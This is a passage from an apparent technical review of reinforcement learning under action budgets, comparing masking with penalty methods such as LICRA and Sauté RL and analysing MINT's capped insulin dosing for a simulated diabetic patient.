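Other experiments support this. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to drive a car up a mountain and unload goods at the top. Three standard methods, including proximal policy optimization, learned to drive well up the mountain, but unloaded everything while the car was still low down. Wang and colleagues note that the limit itself is easy to enforce, and that the hard part is exploration. Their remedy is to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, and to multiply this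 bonus by

$$\frac{I(s) + \alpha}{I_{\max} + \alpha},$$

where $I(s)$ is the amount of the resource left, $I_{\max}$ is the starting amount and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Exploring with a full load of goods therefore pays more than exploring with an empty car. On some tasks the agent needed up to ten times less experience than with other exploration methods.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Sparse-Executing Actions via Sparsity Regularization*, describe the same waste in air combat, where an agent exploring at random uses up its limited missiles before it has engaged its opponent. They object to masks because writing them requires knowing the task well. Their algorithm instead uses each action less often for a number of episodes, checks whether the score improves, and then steers the policy away from actions that seem best used rarely. Either method might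 have helped the air-conditioning agent without a forecast rule, although nobody seems to have tried them on this problem.

A second difficulty could appear once the agent begins to succeed. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, study actions that are invalid in most states but essential in a few. Each time the agent learns that such an action is useless in an ordinary state, it changes network weights that also affect the rare states. If the action is worse than the alternatives in every state visited so far, and the network represents the rare state $s^*$ in a similar way, then after $T$ updates

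$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ adds up the suppression from each update. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability of descending a staircase while standing on one fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 during the first 50 million frames. With masking it stayed at roughly 0.5 or higher.

A shut-off in a quiet hour is wasteful but valid, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But an agent that learns not to switch off at a load of 0.7 may also become somewhat less likely to switch off at a load of 1.3. The forecast mask prevents this because it doesn't change the shut-off's logit during quiet hours.

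### The cap and the forecast rule do different jobs

The legal cap limits how often the company may act, while the forecast rule is a human judgement about when acting makes sense. Only the forecast rule made the agent useful, and it may even account for most of the benefit. With perfect forecasts and a threshold of 1.20, the mask allows shut-offs only in the quarter-hours at or just below the danger level. A company could switch off whenever the forecast exceeds 1.20 until it has used its three shut-offs. The reported results compare the masks with each other but not with this simple rule, so it is hard to tell how much the learning added.

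When used as a hard mask, the forecast rule also causes errors that the agent can't correct. If the true load in a quarter-hour is 1.40, the forecast falls below 1.20 about 2% of the time with $\sigma = 0.10$ and about 31% of the time with $\sigma = 0.40$. The mask then forbids a shut-off that the company needs, and the day is lost. The mask also allows a shut-off at a harmless load of 1.00 equally often, so the agent can waste one. Part of the decline down the last column therefore comes from the rule itself, and training can't remove it.

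Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) describe a battery controller in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*. A hard mask enforces physical limits, such as how full the battery may be and how fast its power may change, while forecast-based advice about whether a trade is worthwhile only shifts the agent's preferences. In tests on New York electricity prices from spring 2020, the advice changed 185 of 33,600 decisions, always to doing nothing. It raised average profit from \$16.45 to \$18.04 per two-week window, a small gain compared with the standard deviation of about \$10 between trained policies. The advice could not replace the mask, since each policy broke the limit on power changes about 23 times when the physical safeguards were removed and the advice was kept.

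How well a mask works depends on the judgement behind it. The operations researchers tested two other problems that show this. In a car paint shop, they forced the agent to make certain provably optimal moves whenever they were available. Combined with masks for impossible moves and a rule of thumb, this roughly halved the colour changes for the largest buffer.

The masks for an inventory problem were based on a well-known reordering rule, which tops up the total of stock and pending orders to a fixed level. This rule approaches the best policy as lost sales become very expensive. When a lost sale cost four times as much as holding an item, and delivery times were random, the better of two masks lowered the average cost from 8.31 to 7.93. When the two costs were equal, the masks raised it from 3.27 to 3.56 and 3.79, because they ruled out better orders that the unmasked agent had found.

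The air-conditioning results also come from a single load curve, which was the same every day in training and testing; only the forecast errors changed. A threshold that suits this curve might do badly in a heat wave or in winter. The simulation leaves out how a shut-off affects later load. In a real building, the air conditioning may work harder once it is back on, and three well-timed shut-offs could create a new peak an hour later.

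### When nobody knows the mask in advance

The software can always check the legal cap with a counter. Other restrictions take more computation to check. In civil engineering, for example, checking whether a design change is allowed may take a long simulation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study how much performance an agent loses when it has to learn the mask by trying actions.

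In their model, a forbidden action ends the episode and earns nothing from then on. Whether an action is allowed depends on the sign of a score, which is a linear function with $d$ unknown coefficients. Every attempt reveals the exact score, so a sensible agent needs at most $d$ informative attempts. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with at most one unit of reward per step, the reward lost in the worst case lies between

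$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\, d-1\} \quad\text{and}\quad H \min\{T,\, d\} .$$

With ten steps, 16 unknown coefficients and plenty of episodes, that is between 37.5 and 160 units. The worst case is like a row of doors where only one opens and each wrong guess uses up a whole episode.

In many problems, the agent can test an unknown action at a smaller loss. Reboul and colleagues add a safe route to the doors example, which earns nearly full reward and lets the agent test one door at its end. A wrong guess there loses two units instead of $H$. A standard optimistic algorithm never takes this route, because it assumes that every untried door leads straight to the full reward. Their alternative gives the agent a bonus for reaching an action of unknown status, just large enough to make exploration worthwhile, and the agent then finds the test on the safe route.

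They also criticise the usual workaround, which is to penalise forbidden actions through the reward. Whether an action is allowed is fixed, so one attempt can settle it, while rewards are noisy and need averaging. A penalty mixes the two, so the agent may keep retrying an action that one attempt could have shown to be forbidden. In Huang and Ontañón's game, penalties matched masking only on the smallest map, where one of four penalty settings also scored 40. On the three larger maps, no penalty setting averaged more than 1, while masking still scored 40.

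For the legal cap, nothing about the mask is unknown, so none of this cost arises. The forecast threshold is a different matter. Nobody knew beforehand that 1.20 would work better than 0.80, but a single attempt can't settle it either. A shut-off at the wrong time is still allowed, and the agent sees the effect only at the end of the day, mixed with the effects of its other choices. The researchers found the threshold by training a separate policy for each value. (In physical control, engineers also compute masks from predicted danger, which brings in the errors of the prediction.)

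### Taking the mask away

A masked agent obeys the rule without having to learn it. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the true mask after training, the average score of their best architecture in Craftax fell from 45.6 to $-0.9$. Without the mask, Huang and Ontañón's agents kept some useful behaviour, but on the largest map their score fell from 40 to about 17, and they tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

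Zabounidis and colleagues partly solved this by also training the network to predict which actions are valid. The agent scored 43.2 when it used these predictions instead of the true mask. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which may be good enough for a game but is not a hard limit. For the company, a counter that blocks the fourth shut-off is simpler and more reliable, provided it stays on after training.

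## A cap on how often the agent acts, taught through a large penalty

A designer can leave the fourth shut-off available but penalize it so heavily that the agent learns to stop at three. LICRA, the Learnable Impulse Control Reinforcement Algorithm, is an early method for teaching a cap of "at most $k$ actions" this way. Mguni and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Timing is Everything*, and they state that it keeps the agent within its budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. This guarantee holds only if the penalty is large enough and training has fully succeeded, so it doesn't cover the period when the agent is still learning.

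### One policy proposes, another decides

In control theory, impulse control means changing a system through separate actions at times the controller chooses, with a cost for each action. Economists use it to explain why shops rarely change prices when each change has a fixed "menu cost".

LICRA splits the agent into two policies. At every step, the first proposes an action, such as how hard to brake, and the second either carries it out or does nothing. Both learn at the same time, but the first learns only from the steps on which the second carries out its action.

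The split helps most when actions are continuous. Suppose a car can accelerate by any amount between $-1$ and $1$, and every amount except 0 has a fixed cost. A policy that draws a number from this range will almost never draw exactly 0, so it incurs the cost at nearly every step. LICRA's second policy can choose 0 directly.

To decide whether to act, the method compares two values:

$$A(s) = \max_{a \neq 0}\bigl[\, r(s,a) - c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, v(s') \,\bigr], \qquad W(s) = r(s,0) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, v(s') .$$

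$A(s)$ is the value of the best action after subtracting its cost, and $W(s)$ is the value of waiting. In both, $v(s')$ is the value of the next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards a little less weight. The value of the present state is the larger of $A(s)$ and $W(s)$, so acting is optimal when $A(s) \ge W(s)$.

Mguni and colleagues illustrate this with a six-by-six grid. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward in the opposite corner, and each move it makes carries a penalty of 1. Near the start, a wind pushes the agent one square along both axes at every step, without penalty. The best policy is to wait for two steps and then make one jump to the goal.

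They prove that a simple learning algorithm built on this comparison finds the best policy when it stores a separate value for each state and action. A second proof covers linear approximations of these values. Neither proof covers the larger experiments, where both policies are neural networks.

### The counter and the charge

So far each action has a cost, but nothing limits how many the agent takes. For the cap, LICRA uses state augmentation: the agent also observes a counter $z_t$ of the interventions it has left, which starts at $k$. The reward then depends on the counter:

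$$\tilde r(s_t, z_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} r(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } z_t \ge 0, \\ -\Delta & \text{if } z_t < 0 . \end{cases}$$

The agent may still intervene when the counter is at zero. If it does, the counter goes negative and the agent receives $-\Delta$ at every step from then on.

This technique comes from *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), short for "safety augmented". Its budget can limit any cost that is never negative, such as the time a pendulum spends near an unsafe angle. The paper first sets the penalty for exceeding the budget to infinity. Any policy with a finite expected cost must then stay within the budget with probability one, since any chance of a breach would make the expected cost infinite. Computers can't train on infinite numbers, so in practice the penalty is large but finite. As it grows, the best achievable value converges to the value under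 the infinite penalty, but this convergence doesn't guarantee zero breaches at any particular finite penalty.

Randomness is one reason for the gap. Suppose an action gains 1 unit of reward but has a small probability $p$ of causing a breach, which carries a penalty of 200. The agent does better on average by taking the action whenever $p$ is below 0.5%. A count limit avoids this problem because the agent's own action determines whether the cap is broken.

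Sauté RL changes only the environment, so it works with many learning algorithms. The counter also lets one policy serve several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. Apart from a few outlying runs, these policies performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets. When the researchers removed the counter in a double-pendulum task, the agent left part of its budget unused and performed worse. This is the problem from the two-day example, where an agent that can't remember its past interventions has to be too cautious.

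### How large the charge must be

Suppose the designer in the two-day example penalizes only a second intervention. With a penalty of 2, an agent that has already intervened still gains 1 by taking a 3 on day two. It therefore intervenes twice when an episode offers a 3 on both days, which happens a quarter of the time. Any other penalty between 1 and 3 gives the same result. Below 1, the agent breaks the cap in every episode. Above 3, a second intervention always lowers the total reward, so the agent behaves exactly as it would under a hard cap.

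The designer therefore has to know the most reward that an extra intervention could bring. If one intervention in a thousand is worth 100, a penalty of 4 won't prevent that one.

LICRA's own rule applies the penalty later than this. The counter goes negative only after the extra action, so the agent keeps the reward for that action and is penalized from the next step on. The two-day example has no step after day two, so the agent would intervene on both days and never be penalized, however large $\Delta$ was. A designer can fix this by computing the reward from the updated counter.

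In long episodes the charges add up, so each one can be small. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient size for a charge that repeats forever, in a world without randomness:

$$\Delta > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max} .$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards, and $H$ is the longest possible delay, in steps, between an unsafe action and the first penalty. For LICRA's cap, $H = 1$. With rewards between 0 and 3 and $\gamma = 0.99$, any $\Delta$ above about 0.03 is enough, because an extra action gains at most 3 and the later penalties add up to $99\Delta$. A car going too fast to stop might take ten steps to crash, which would require a penalty of about 0.32.

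Real episodes end, however, and if only ten steps remain after the extra action, a penalty of 0.03 per step removes 0.3 in total, which doesn't cancel a gain of 3. The rule also gives the agent no reason to stop after its first breach, because every action then brings the same $-\Delta$. The total penalty for a hundred extra interventions is therefore no larger than for one.

More generally, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, for systems without randomness, some finite penalty always makes the best policy avoid failure wherever it can. Every larger penalty works too, which helps because the smallest one often can't be computed. But they warn that very large penalties can hurt exploration and cause numerical problems.

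Sootla and colleagues saw signs of this with the double pendulum. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying runs, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems. Average performance peaked at a penalty of 1,000. The differences were fairly small, and at least 95% of runs stayed within the budget at every setting.

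*ROSARL* (2023) estimates the penalty during training from the agent's predictions of future reward, so the designer does not have to choose it. The learned penalty is meant to minimise the probability of reaching unsafe states, but the agent can still reach them while the estimate is poor.

### What "almost surely" leaves out

For the budget version, Mguni and colleagues prove that the problem with the penalty included has a well-defined best policy, which depends on the counter, and that repeated updates converge to its value. The theorem doesn't establish that this policy never breaks the cap. Whether the policy stays within the cap depends on $\Delta$, which they describe only as "large enough".

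Some learning algorithms also prevent the agent from ever fully ruling out an action. One version of LICRA trains its deciding policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives the agent a bonus for varying its choices. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show in *Viability of Future Actions* that with such a bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the constraint exactly, although larger penalties come closer.

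The two-day example gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the agent has used its intervention, day two offers a 3, and the charge is 4. Intervening is now worth $-1$ and waiting is worth 0. If $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus, the best policy under SAC's objective intervenes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1/\alpha}} ,$$

which is 27% for $\alpha = 1$. A charge of 10 lowers it to 0.09%. After training, the designer can have the agent always take its most probable action, and the 2025 paper proves that this is safe once the penalty is above some finite threshold. For that to help, training must have found the best policy or something close to it.

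During training, the agent learns about the penalty by breaking the cap. An untrained agent that intervenes half the time breaks the cap in a quarter of two-day episodes. In the air-conditioning problem, such an agent would switch the air conditioning off 48 times on an average day, but the law allows only three. Sootla and colleagues say that their method doesn't address violations during training.

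In their pendulum experiments, three algorithms using the counter and penalty were tested on 500 runs each, and every run stayed within the budget. For a single algorithm, 500 clean runs are still compatible with a breach rate of up to about 0.6%. In another task, a simulated car had to reach a goal with a budget of about 20. The average cost in the training data was 0.22, and at least 99% of episodes had no cost. The remaining episodes must have averaged at least 22, so some exceeded the budget. A standard method with an adjustable multiplier did far worse. Its average cost of 16.65 was within the budget, but a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 51 or more.

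Blocking would have been a simpler way to cap the number of actions. LICRA already has a counter, so the software could make the agent wait whenever the counter is at zero, and the cap would hold from the first step of training. LICRA borrows the penalty from *Sauté RL*, where blocking is much harder because the software would have to predict where the pendulum will swing before it could tell which actions to forbid.

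### What the experiments tested

The main experiments charge the agent for each action and set no maximum. They compare LICRA with SAC and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), using each algorithm both alone and inside LICRA. The average final scores were:

| Task | Cost of an action | LICRA with SAC | SAC alone | LICRA with PPO | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 5 | 98.03 | 61.20 | 58.84 | 49.77 |
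| Driving on a highway | fixed cost plus acceleration squared | 1.75 | 0.37 | 2.63 | 0.24 |
| Managing a portfolio | 1 | | | 26.40 | 19.60 |

The landing task is Lunar Lander, a standard test where the agent fires engines to land softly between two flags. LICRA with SAC did best by a wide margin, but LICRA with PPO scored slightly below SAC alone, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered about as much as the split into two policies. LICRA with SAC also learned fastest and scored highest when actions carried no penalty, so part of its advantage comes from easier learning and has little to do with saving actions.

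On the highway, the car has to avoid other vehicles while keeping a reasonable speed. Mguni and colleagues suggest that LICRA did well partly because it can easily choose zero acceleration, while the other agents are penalized at every step. This is a real advantage, but a much simpler change, such as treating any acceleration close to zero as exactly zero, might have achieved some of it. The results come from only five training runs per method.

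In the portfolio task, at each of 75 steps, the agent can move a tenth of its risky holdings into a safe asset, move a tenth of its safe holdings into the risky one, or do nothing. Its reward depends on its final wealth, and each transfer costs a fee of 1. This comparison is the best supported of the three because it has 20 training runs.

Two further driving experiments tested whether LICRA acts in the right places. In one, the car lost speed unless it accelerated, and it was penalized for driving too slowly in any of three zones. As the fixed penalty for accelerating rose, the agent concentrated on avoiding the slow-driving penalty in the zone where it was highest. In the other, the car had to stop inside a target area on a lane 500 units long. LICRA's lead over PPO was largest when the target covered 50 units and shrank as the target grew. This fits the idea that deciding separately when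 to act helps most when few moments call for action.

An appendix contains the only test with a budget. The car has a limited amount of fuel, each action uses fuel in proportion to its size, and running out brings a large negative reward. Most of the other methods learned nothing, probably because random driving soon emptied the tank. LICRA could explore while coasting. Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits the average cost, matched LICRA in some training runs but was slower and less consistent.

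This is good evidence that LICRA can learn with scarce fuel. It is little evidence that LICRA prevents every breach, since the comparison measures performance, not how often each agent ran out. The budget also limits the total size of the actions, so many gentle actions can use as much fuel as a few strong ones. None of the experiments tests a maximum of $k$ actions.

### Later work on a maximum number of actions

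*When to Sense and Control?* (2024) treats a cost per interaction and a hard maximum of $K$ interactions as two separate problems. Each interaction includes both measuring the system and choosing a new control, so skipping one also means going longer without a new measurement.

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), an assistant helps a human chess player. In the simplest version it may override the player at most once per game. The human chooses every later move, so the assistant can value a position by how well this player usually does from there. The gain from replacing the player's choice with move $a$ in position $s$ is

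$$Q^{H}(s,a) - V^{H}(s),$$

where $V^H(s)$ is the player's expected result without help and $Q^H(s,a)$ is the expected result if the assistant plays $a$ and the human continues. If an override raises the expected score from 0.40 to 0.55, the gain is 0.15. Looking back over a finished game, the best moment to intervene is the one with the largest gain. During the game, the assistant doesn't know what gains will come later, so it has to decide whether 0.15 is worth its only intervention. This is the same decision as on day one of the two-day example.

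MINT, a later method that Mguni and colleagues tested on simulated insulin treatment, replaces the charge with action masking.

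## Forty insulin interventions a day for a simulated patient

MINT, short for Multi-timescale Intervention Network Training, enforces its cap by masking. In a 2026 test, an agent could intervene at most 40 times a day to control the blood sugar of a simulated teenager with type 1 diabetes. The agent stayed within the cap and kept blood sugar in the target range for 90.9% of the day. An agent trained without the cap did slightly better, so the cap doesn't explain this result.

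### Why insulin is a hard test

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose), so they inject it or wear a pump. The usual target is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and "time in range" is the share of the day that glucose stays between those values. Too much insulin pushes glucose below 70, which can lead to loss of consciousness, coma or death. Too little lets it rise above 180, and over the years high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart. A maximum number of doses can help prevent only low glucose, and it may make high glucose more likely.

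Insulin also works slowly. A rapid-acting dose has its strongest effect 90 to 120 minutes after the injection. An agent that gives a dose for high glucose and measures no change ten minutes later may give another. The two doses then act together, which clinicians call insulin stacking, and glucose can fall too far. Nobody can take a dose back, so the harm may come an hour after the agent has stopped acting.

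### What the agent observes and decides

Each episode is one day, divided into 288 steps of five minutes. At each step the agent can give a bolus, a fast dose that people usually take with a meal, or basal insulin, the slow background supply. In MINT, a basal dose $p_t$ adds to a reservoir $z_t$ that drains over time:

$$z_{t+1} = 0.9\, z_t + 0.2\, p_t .$$

The reservoir halves about every 33 minutes, and the simulated body then needs more time to absorb the insulin. Every dose drains at the same rate, so a level of 0.4 left by one recent dose falls as fast as a level of 0.4 left by several older ones. The agent therefore needs only the current level, not a list of all past basal doses.

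The agent observes the augmented state

$$\hat y_t = (x_t,\; z_t,\; b_t),$$

where $x_t$ contains the glucose readings and insulin doses of the past hour, meal announcements and the time of day, and $b_t$ contains the remaining budgets. When the researchers hid $z_t$ from the agent in one training run, time in range fell from 91.0% to 88.8%. The drop was small, probably because the recent doses in $x_t$ reveal most of what $z_t$ contains.

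Like LICRA, MINT separates the decision to act from the choice of dose. A selector compares the expected values of doing nothing, giving a bolus and giving basal insulin, and picks one. If it picks insulin, a separate policy for that kind sets the dose. The researchers compared MINT with a flat policy, which sets both doses at once at every step.

### Why the budget never goes negative

The agent has two budgets. It may intervene 40 times a day in total, and at most 12 of these interventions may be boluses. Write $L^i(s,a)$ for the amount that action $a$ draws from budget $i$, and $b^i$ for what remains of that budget. The feasible set now contains only the actions that both budgets can cover:

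$$\mathcal{F}(\hat y) = \{\, a : L^i(s,a) \le b^i \ \text{ for every } i \,\} .$$

With five interventions left but no boluses, for example, the agent may still give basal insulin.

The argument from the garden's rain barrel works for both budgets at once. Written as a proof by induction, it shows that no balance is negative at the start and that no step makes one negative. At the start of the day the balances are 40 and 12. Now suppose that neither balance is negative at step $t$. The null action draws nothing from either budget, so the feasible set always contains at least one action. Whichever feasible action the agent takes draws no more than the balance, so

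$$b^i_{t+1} = b^i_t - L^i(s_t, a_t) \ge 0 .$$

Both balances are therefore zero or more at the end of the day, so the agent makes at most 40 interventions and gives at most 12 boluses.

The cap would hold even with a broken glucose sensor. The same method can't guarantee a maximum number of minutes below 70 mg/dL, because insulin from earlier doses may keep lowering glucose after the agent stops.

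### Results for one simulated patient

The researchers trained each method for 200,000 steps, or nearly 700 simulated days. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested each policy on five days. Every day had the same patient and meal scenario. An activation in the table is one dose of either kind of insulin.

| Method | Time in range | Test days that ended early | Activations per day | Insulin per day (units) |
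|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 90.9% | 0% | 40.0 | 4.38 |
| Flat policy | 64.7% | 0% | 43.8 | 3.71 |
| PPO | 12.6% | 40% | 41.7 | 0.57 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 11.1% | 32% | 30.7 | 0.50 |
| CPO | 11.9% | 44% | 27.0 | 0.34 |

Lagrangian PPO is PPO with an adjustable penalty on interventions, and CPO is Constrained Policy Optimization. The strongest alternative to MINT held each choice of doses for 15 minutes and reached 69.5%. MINT's worst training run reached 89.5%, which was higher than the best run of any other method (85.6%).

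The flat policy is the fairest comparison with MINT, because it had the same observations, the same budget and almost exactly the same number of training updates. On one test day, the flat policy gave no insulin for the first six hours and 15 minutes, while glucose rose to 255. MINT began giving insulin at once and kept glucose between 127 and 179 all day. Both policies obeyed the cap, but MINT kept the patient in range for about six more hours a day on average.

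These numbers come from one simulated patient, and the researchers also used the test days to choose the training settings. They state that the experiment does not establish clinical safety or efficacy.

### How a policy can give 43.8 doses with a budget of 40

The flat policy averaged 43.8 activations a day, yet the researchers recorded no budget violations. It intervened on exactly 40 steps a day, and on about four of them it gave bolus and basal insulin together. The activation count includes both doses, while the diabetes budget apparently counts the step only once. MINT's selector picks one kind of insulin at a time, so its two counts are the same.

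Under this rule, a policy could give up to 52 doses a day by giving all 12 boluses on steps when it also gives basal insulin. The same ambiguity came up with the garden's four valves. A formula in the researchers' appendix counts the two kinds of insulin separately, and under that formula 43.8 would exceed the cap.

### Why the penalty-based methods gave too little insulin

Lagrangian PPO's 11.1% time in range is 32 of the 288 steps. In almost every episode, glucose under Lagrangian PPO and CPO was in range only for the first 32 steps, then climbed and settled between 255 and 375. Both methods gave less than an eighth as much insulin as MINT. The simulation stopped early on about a third of Lagrangian PPO's test days and 44% of CPO's because glucose had reached a dangerous level. That level must have been too high, since no method ever let glucose fall below 70.

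These two methods also made the fewest interventions. A limit on the number of interventions can't detect this kind of harm, since an agent that does nothing all day always complies.

The researchers say that a penalty discourages the interventions the patient needs, but they warn against concluding that constrained reinforcement learning can't control glucose. Plain PPO reached only 12.6% even without a penalty. Both versions of PPO, as well as CPO, learn only from recent experience and then discard it. In 200,000 steps, the PPO versions made 100 rounds of policy updates and CPO made 50. MINT and the flat policy reuse old experience, which allowed about 195,000 updates. The methods that reused experience all reached at least 64%, while the others stayed between 11% and 13%. The choice of learning algorithm may therefore explain the whole gap.

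The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare a hard budget with a penalty, because Lagrangian PPO used both.

Results from another simulator support the warning. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested CPO and Lagrangian PPO on patients with type 1 and type 2 diabetes. On the patients used for training, CPO reached 87.3% time in range and Lagrangian PPO reached 85.3%. The task was probably easier, because the agent could also recommend food and basal insulin was already set to suit the patient's weight. The methods also had to limit a different cost, which reflected the predicted danger from glucose and included extra penalties for frequent interventions and for exceeding daily caps. Still, the results show that these algorithms can control simulated glucose when the set-up suits them.

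On patients the agents hadn't seen in training, time in range fell to 76.7% for CPO and 75.2% for Lagrangian PPO. MINT's cap of 40 interventions a day would hold for any new patient, because the proof doesn't depend on the patient, but its 90.9% time in range might not.

MINT's developers also ran a stock-management test, which gives better evidence about the effect of the Lagrangian penalty. Under a hard budget of 60 orders, plain PPO met 98.6% of customer demand and Lagrangian PPO met 61.5%. Both used the same learning algorithm and hard budget, so the penalty probably caused the gap, although results varied widely across the five Lagrangian runs. The penalty applied to every order the agent proposed, including those the software blocked, and this may have taught the agent to order too little.

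### What kept glucose above 70

Glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL under any method, but we can't attribute that to the budget. Every method had a shield, which projected the glucose trend 30 minutes ahead and blocked all insulin if the projection was too low. The shield also blocked basal insulin whenever the reservoir $z_t$ would have risen above 0.8. An agent trained with the shield but without the hard budget gave 82.6 doses a day, more than twice the cap, and its simulated patient also spent no time below 70 mg/dL.

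The shield's glucose and reservoir checks blocked insulin on 67.5% of all steps with MINT, compared with 46.3% with the flat policy. On the test day described earlier, MINT filled the reservoir almost to the limit within an hour and held it there for 19 hours. The researchers see this as good use of a safe operating range. It may also show that the shield set the timing of many doses, by blocking insulin until the reservoir had drained enough for another dose.

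The shield alone doesn't explain MINT's lead, because the flat policy had the same shield and did much worse. But the researchers never tested MINT without the shield, so we don't know how often it would have caused low glucose with only the budget to limit it.

### What the cap cost the patient

In the run without the hard budget, the researchers replaced the cap with a small penalty of 0.1 per intervention and stopped showing the agent a remaining balance. They compared it with a MINT run that had the same random seed:

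| | Hard budget of 40 | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0% | 0% |
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 152.8 | 144.3 |
| Activations per day | 40.0 | 82.6 |
| Insulin per day (units) | 4.42 | 5.18 |

With the cap, the patient had high glucose for about 80 more minutes a day. The agent without the cap was already at 98.3% after 20,000 training steps, a tenth of the total. The researchers conclude that the budget causes most of the difficulty in this task and that this patient's glucose is otherwise fairly easy to control.

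The researchers nevertheless present the comparison as evidence for hard budgets, since the other agent used more than twice the allowed number of interventions. That is fair if 40 is a real requirement, because a penalty can't guarantee any maximum, as the two-day example showed. But they tested only one penalty and one random seed, so the result doesn't show how close a better-chosen penalty could have come to 40.

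It is also hard to see whom a cap of 40 would help. The researchers describe it as a clinical limit on injections, but 40 injections a day would be far too many for most people. In *Performance and patients' satisfaction with the A7+TouchCare insulin patch pump system* (2023), a trial comparing two pumps, users gave themselves about four boluses a day. On a pump, one more small change to the basal supply adds little burden, so there is little reason to accept 80 extra minutes of high glucose to avoid it.

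A cap on the number of doses also gives the agent a reason to make each one larger. The average dose was 0.11 units with the hard budget and 0.06 units without it. The capped agent still gave less insulin in total, but the cap didn't guarantee that.

The agent can also run out of interventions before the day ends. On the detailed test day, MINT used its fortieth after 18.8 hours and could give no insulin for the remaining five. Glucose stayed in range that day, but if the patient had eaten a large late snack, the software would have blocked the dose needed to cover it.

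### A tighter budget in a running task

The diabetes experiment used only one budget. To see how performance changes as a budget shrinks, the researchers ran tests in HalfCheetah, a standard simulation in which a two-legged robot earns reward for running. Each episode has 1,000 steps. The agent can apply forces that last one step or forces that fade gradually, much like boluses and basal insulin.

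| Budget per episode | Flat policy: average return | MINT: average return | MINT's return as a share of its unlimited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.8 | 14.8 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 29.4 | 196.5 | 11.9% |
| Unlimited | 1,675.7 | 1,650.5 | 100% |

Without a limit, MINT took one action at almost every step, so a budget of 200 cut its actions to about a fifth and its return to about an eighth. With a budget of 50, it hardly ran at all. The limits probably reduce return by more than these results show, because one of the five unlimited runs failed badly and lowered the average, while the other four averaged about 2,163.

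The cap on insulin reduced performance much less. It roughly halved the number of doses and lowered time in range by about six percentage points. One likely reason is that insulin keeps working between doses, while a runner has to keep pushing.

MINT did better than the flat policy at all three limits, but none of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Each kind of force counts separately toward the budget. The flat policy always uses both kinds, so a budget of 50 lets it act at only 25 moments, while MINT can act at 50.

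MINT also used lasting forces for a larger share of its actions when the budget was tight, about 41% with a budget of 50 or 100 compared with 20% with a budget of 200. That makes sense when every action uses one unit however long its effect lasts. With a drug, though, the longest-lasting actions are also the hardest to correct.

### Limits on doses for real patients

Insulin pumps commonly have settings that cap the size of a single bolus and the basal rate. Dose size matters more for low glucose than the number of doses does. If a pump allowed at most 10 units at a time and 40 doses a day, it could still deliver 400 units, more than ten times the 37 units that pump users in the A7+TouchCare trial needed on an average day. A useful safety limit therefore also has to account for how much insulin is still active, as MINT's shield did with its reservoir.

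Acting often can be safer than acting rarely if each action responds to a recent measurement. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a six-month randomized trial of pumps that adjust basal insulin automatically every few minutes. Among participants whose long-term glucose was already fairly well controlled, pump users spent about 70 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL than those using injections. Among participants with poorer control, the pump lowered HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. Some of those using injections had no continuous glucose sensor, so the groups differed in more than the number of doses. But the trial shows that a system can intervene far more often than a person would and cause less low glucose.

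Trials of learned controllers are much smaller. In a pilot trial described in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026), patients' glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with a neural-network controller and 87.5% with an established algorithm. It was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% and 1.8% of the time, respectively. Even the established algorithm left patients with low glucose for nearly half an hour a day, so MINT is unlikely to prevent it completely in real patients, as it did in simulation.

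Researchers have tested reinforcement learning on patients only in early studies. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports on 16 people with type 2 diabetes whose average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, with no severe low glucose. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention patients receive in a trial. For type 1 diabetes, researchers have tested reinforcement learning on insulin doses for high-fat meals followed by aerobic exercise. The review *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) describes such methods as emerging research tools, not yet an established part of routine care.

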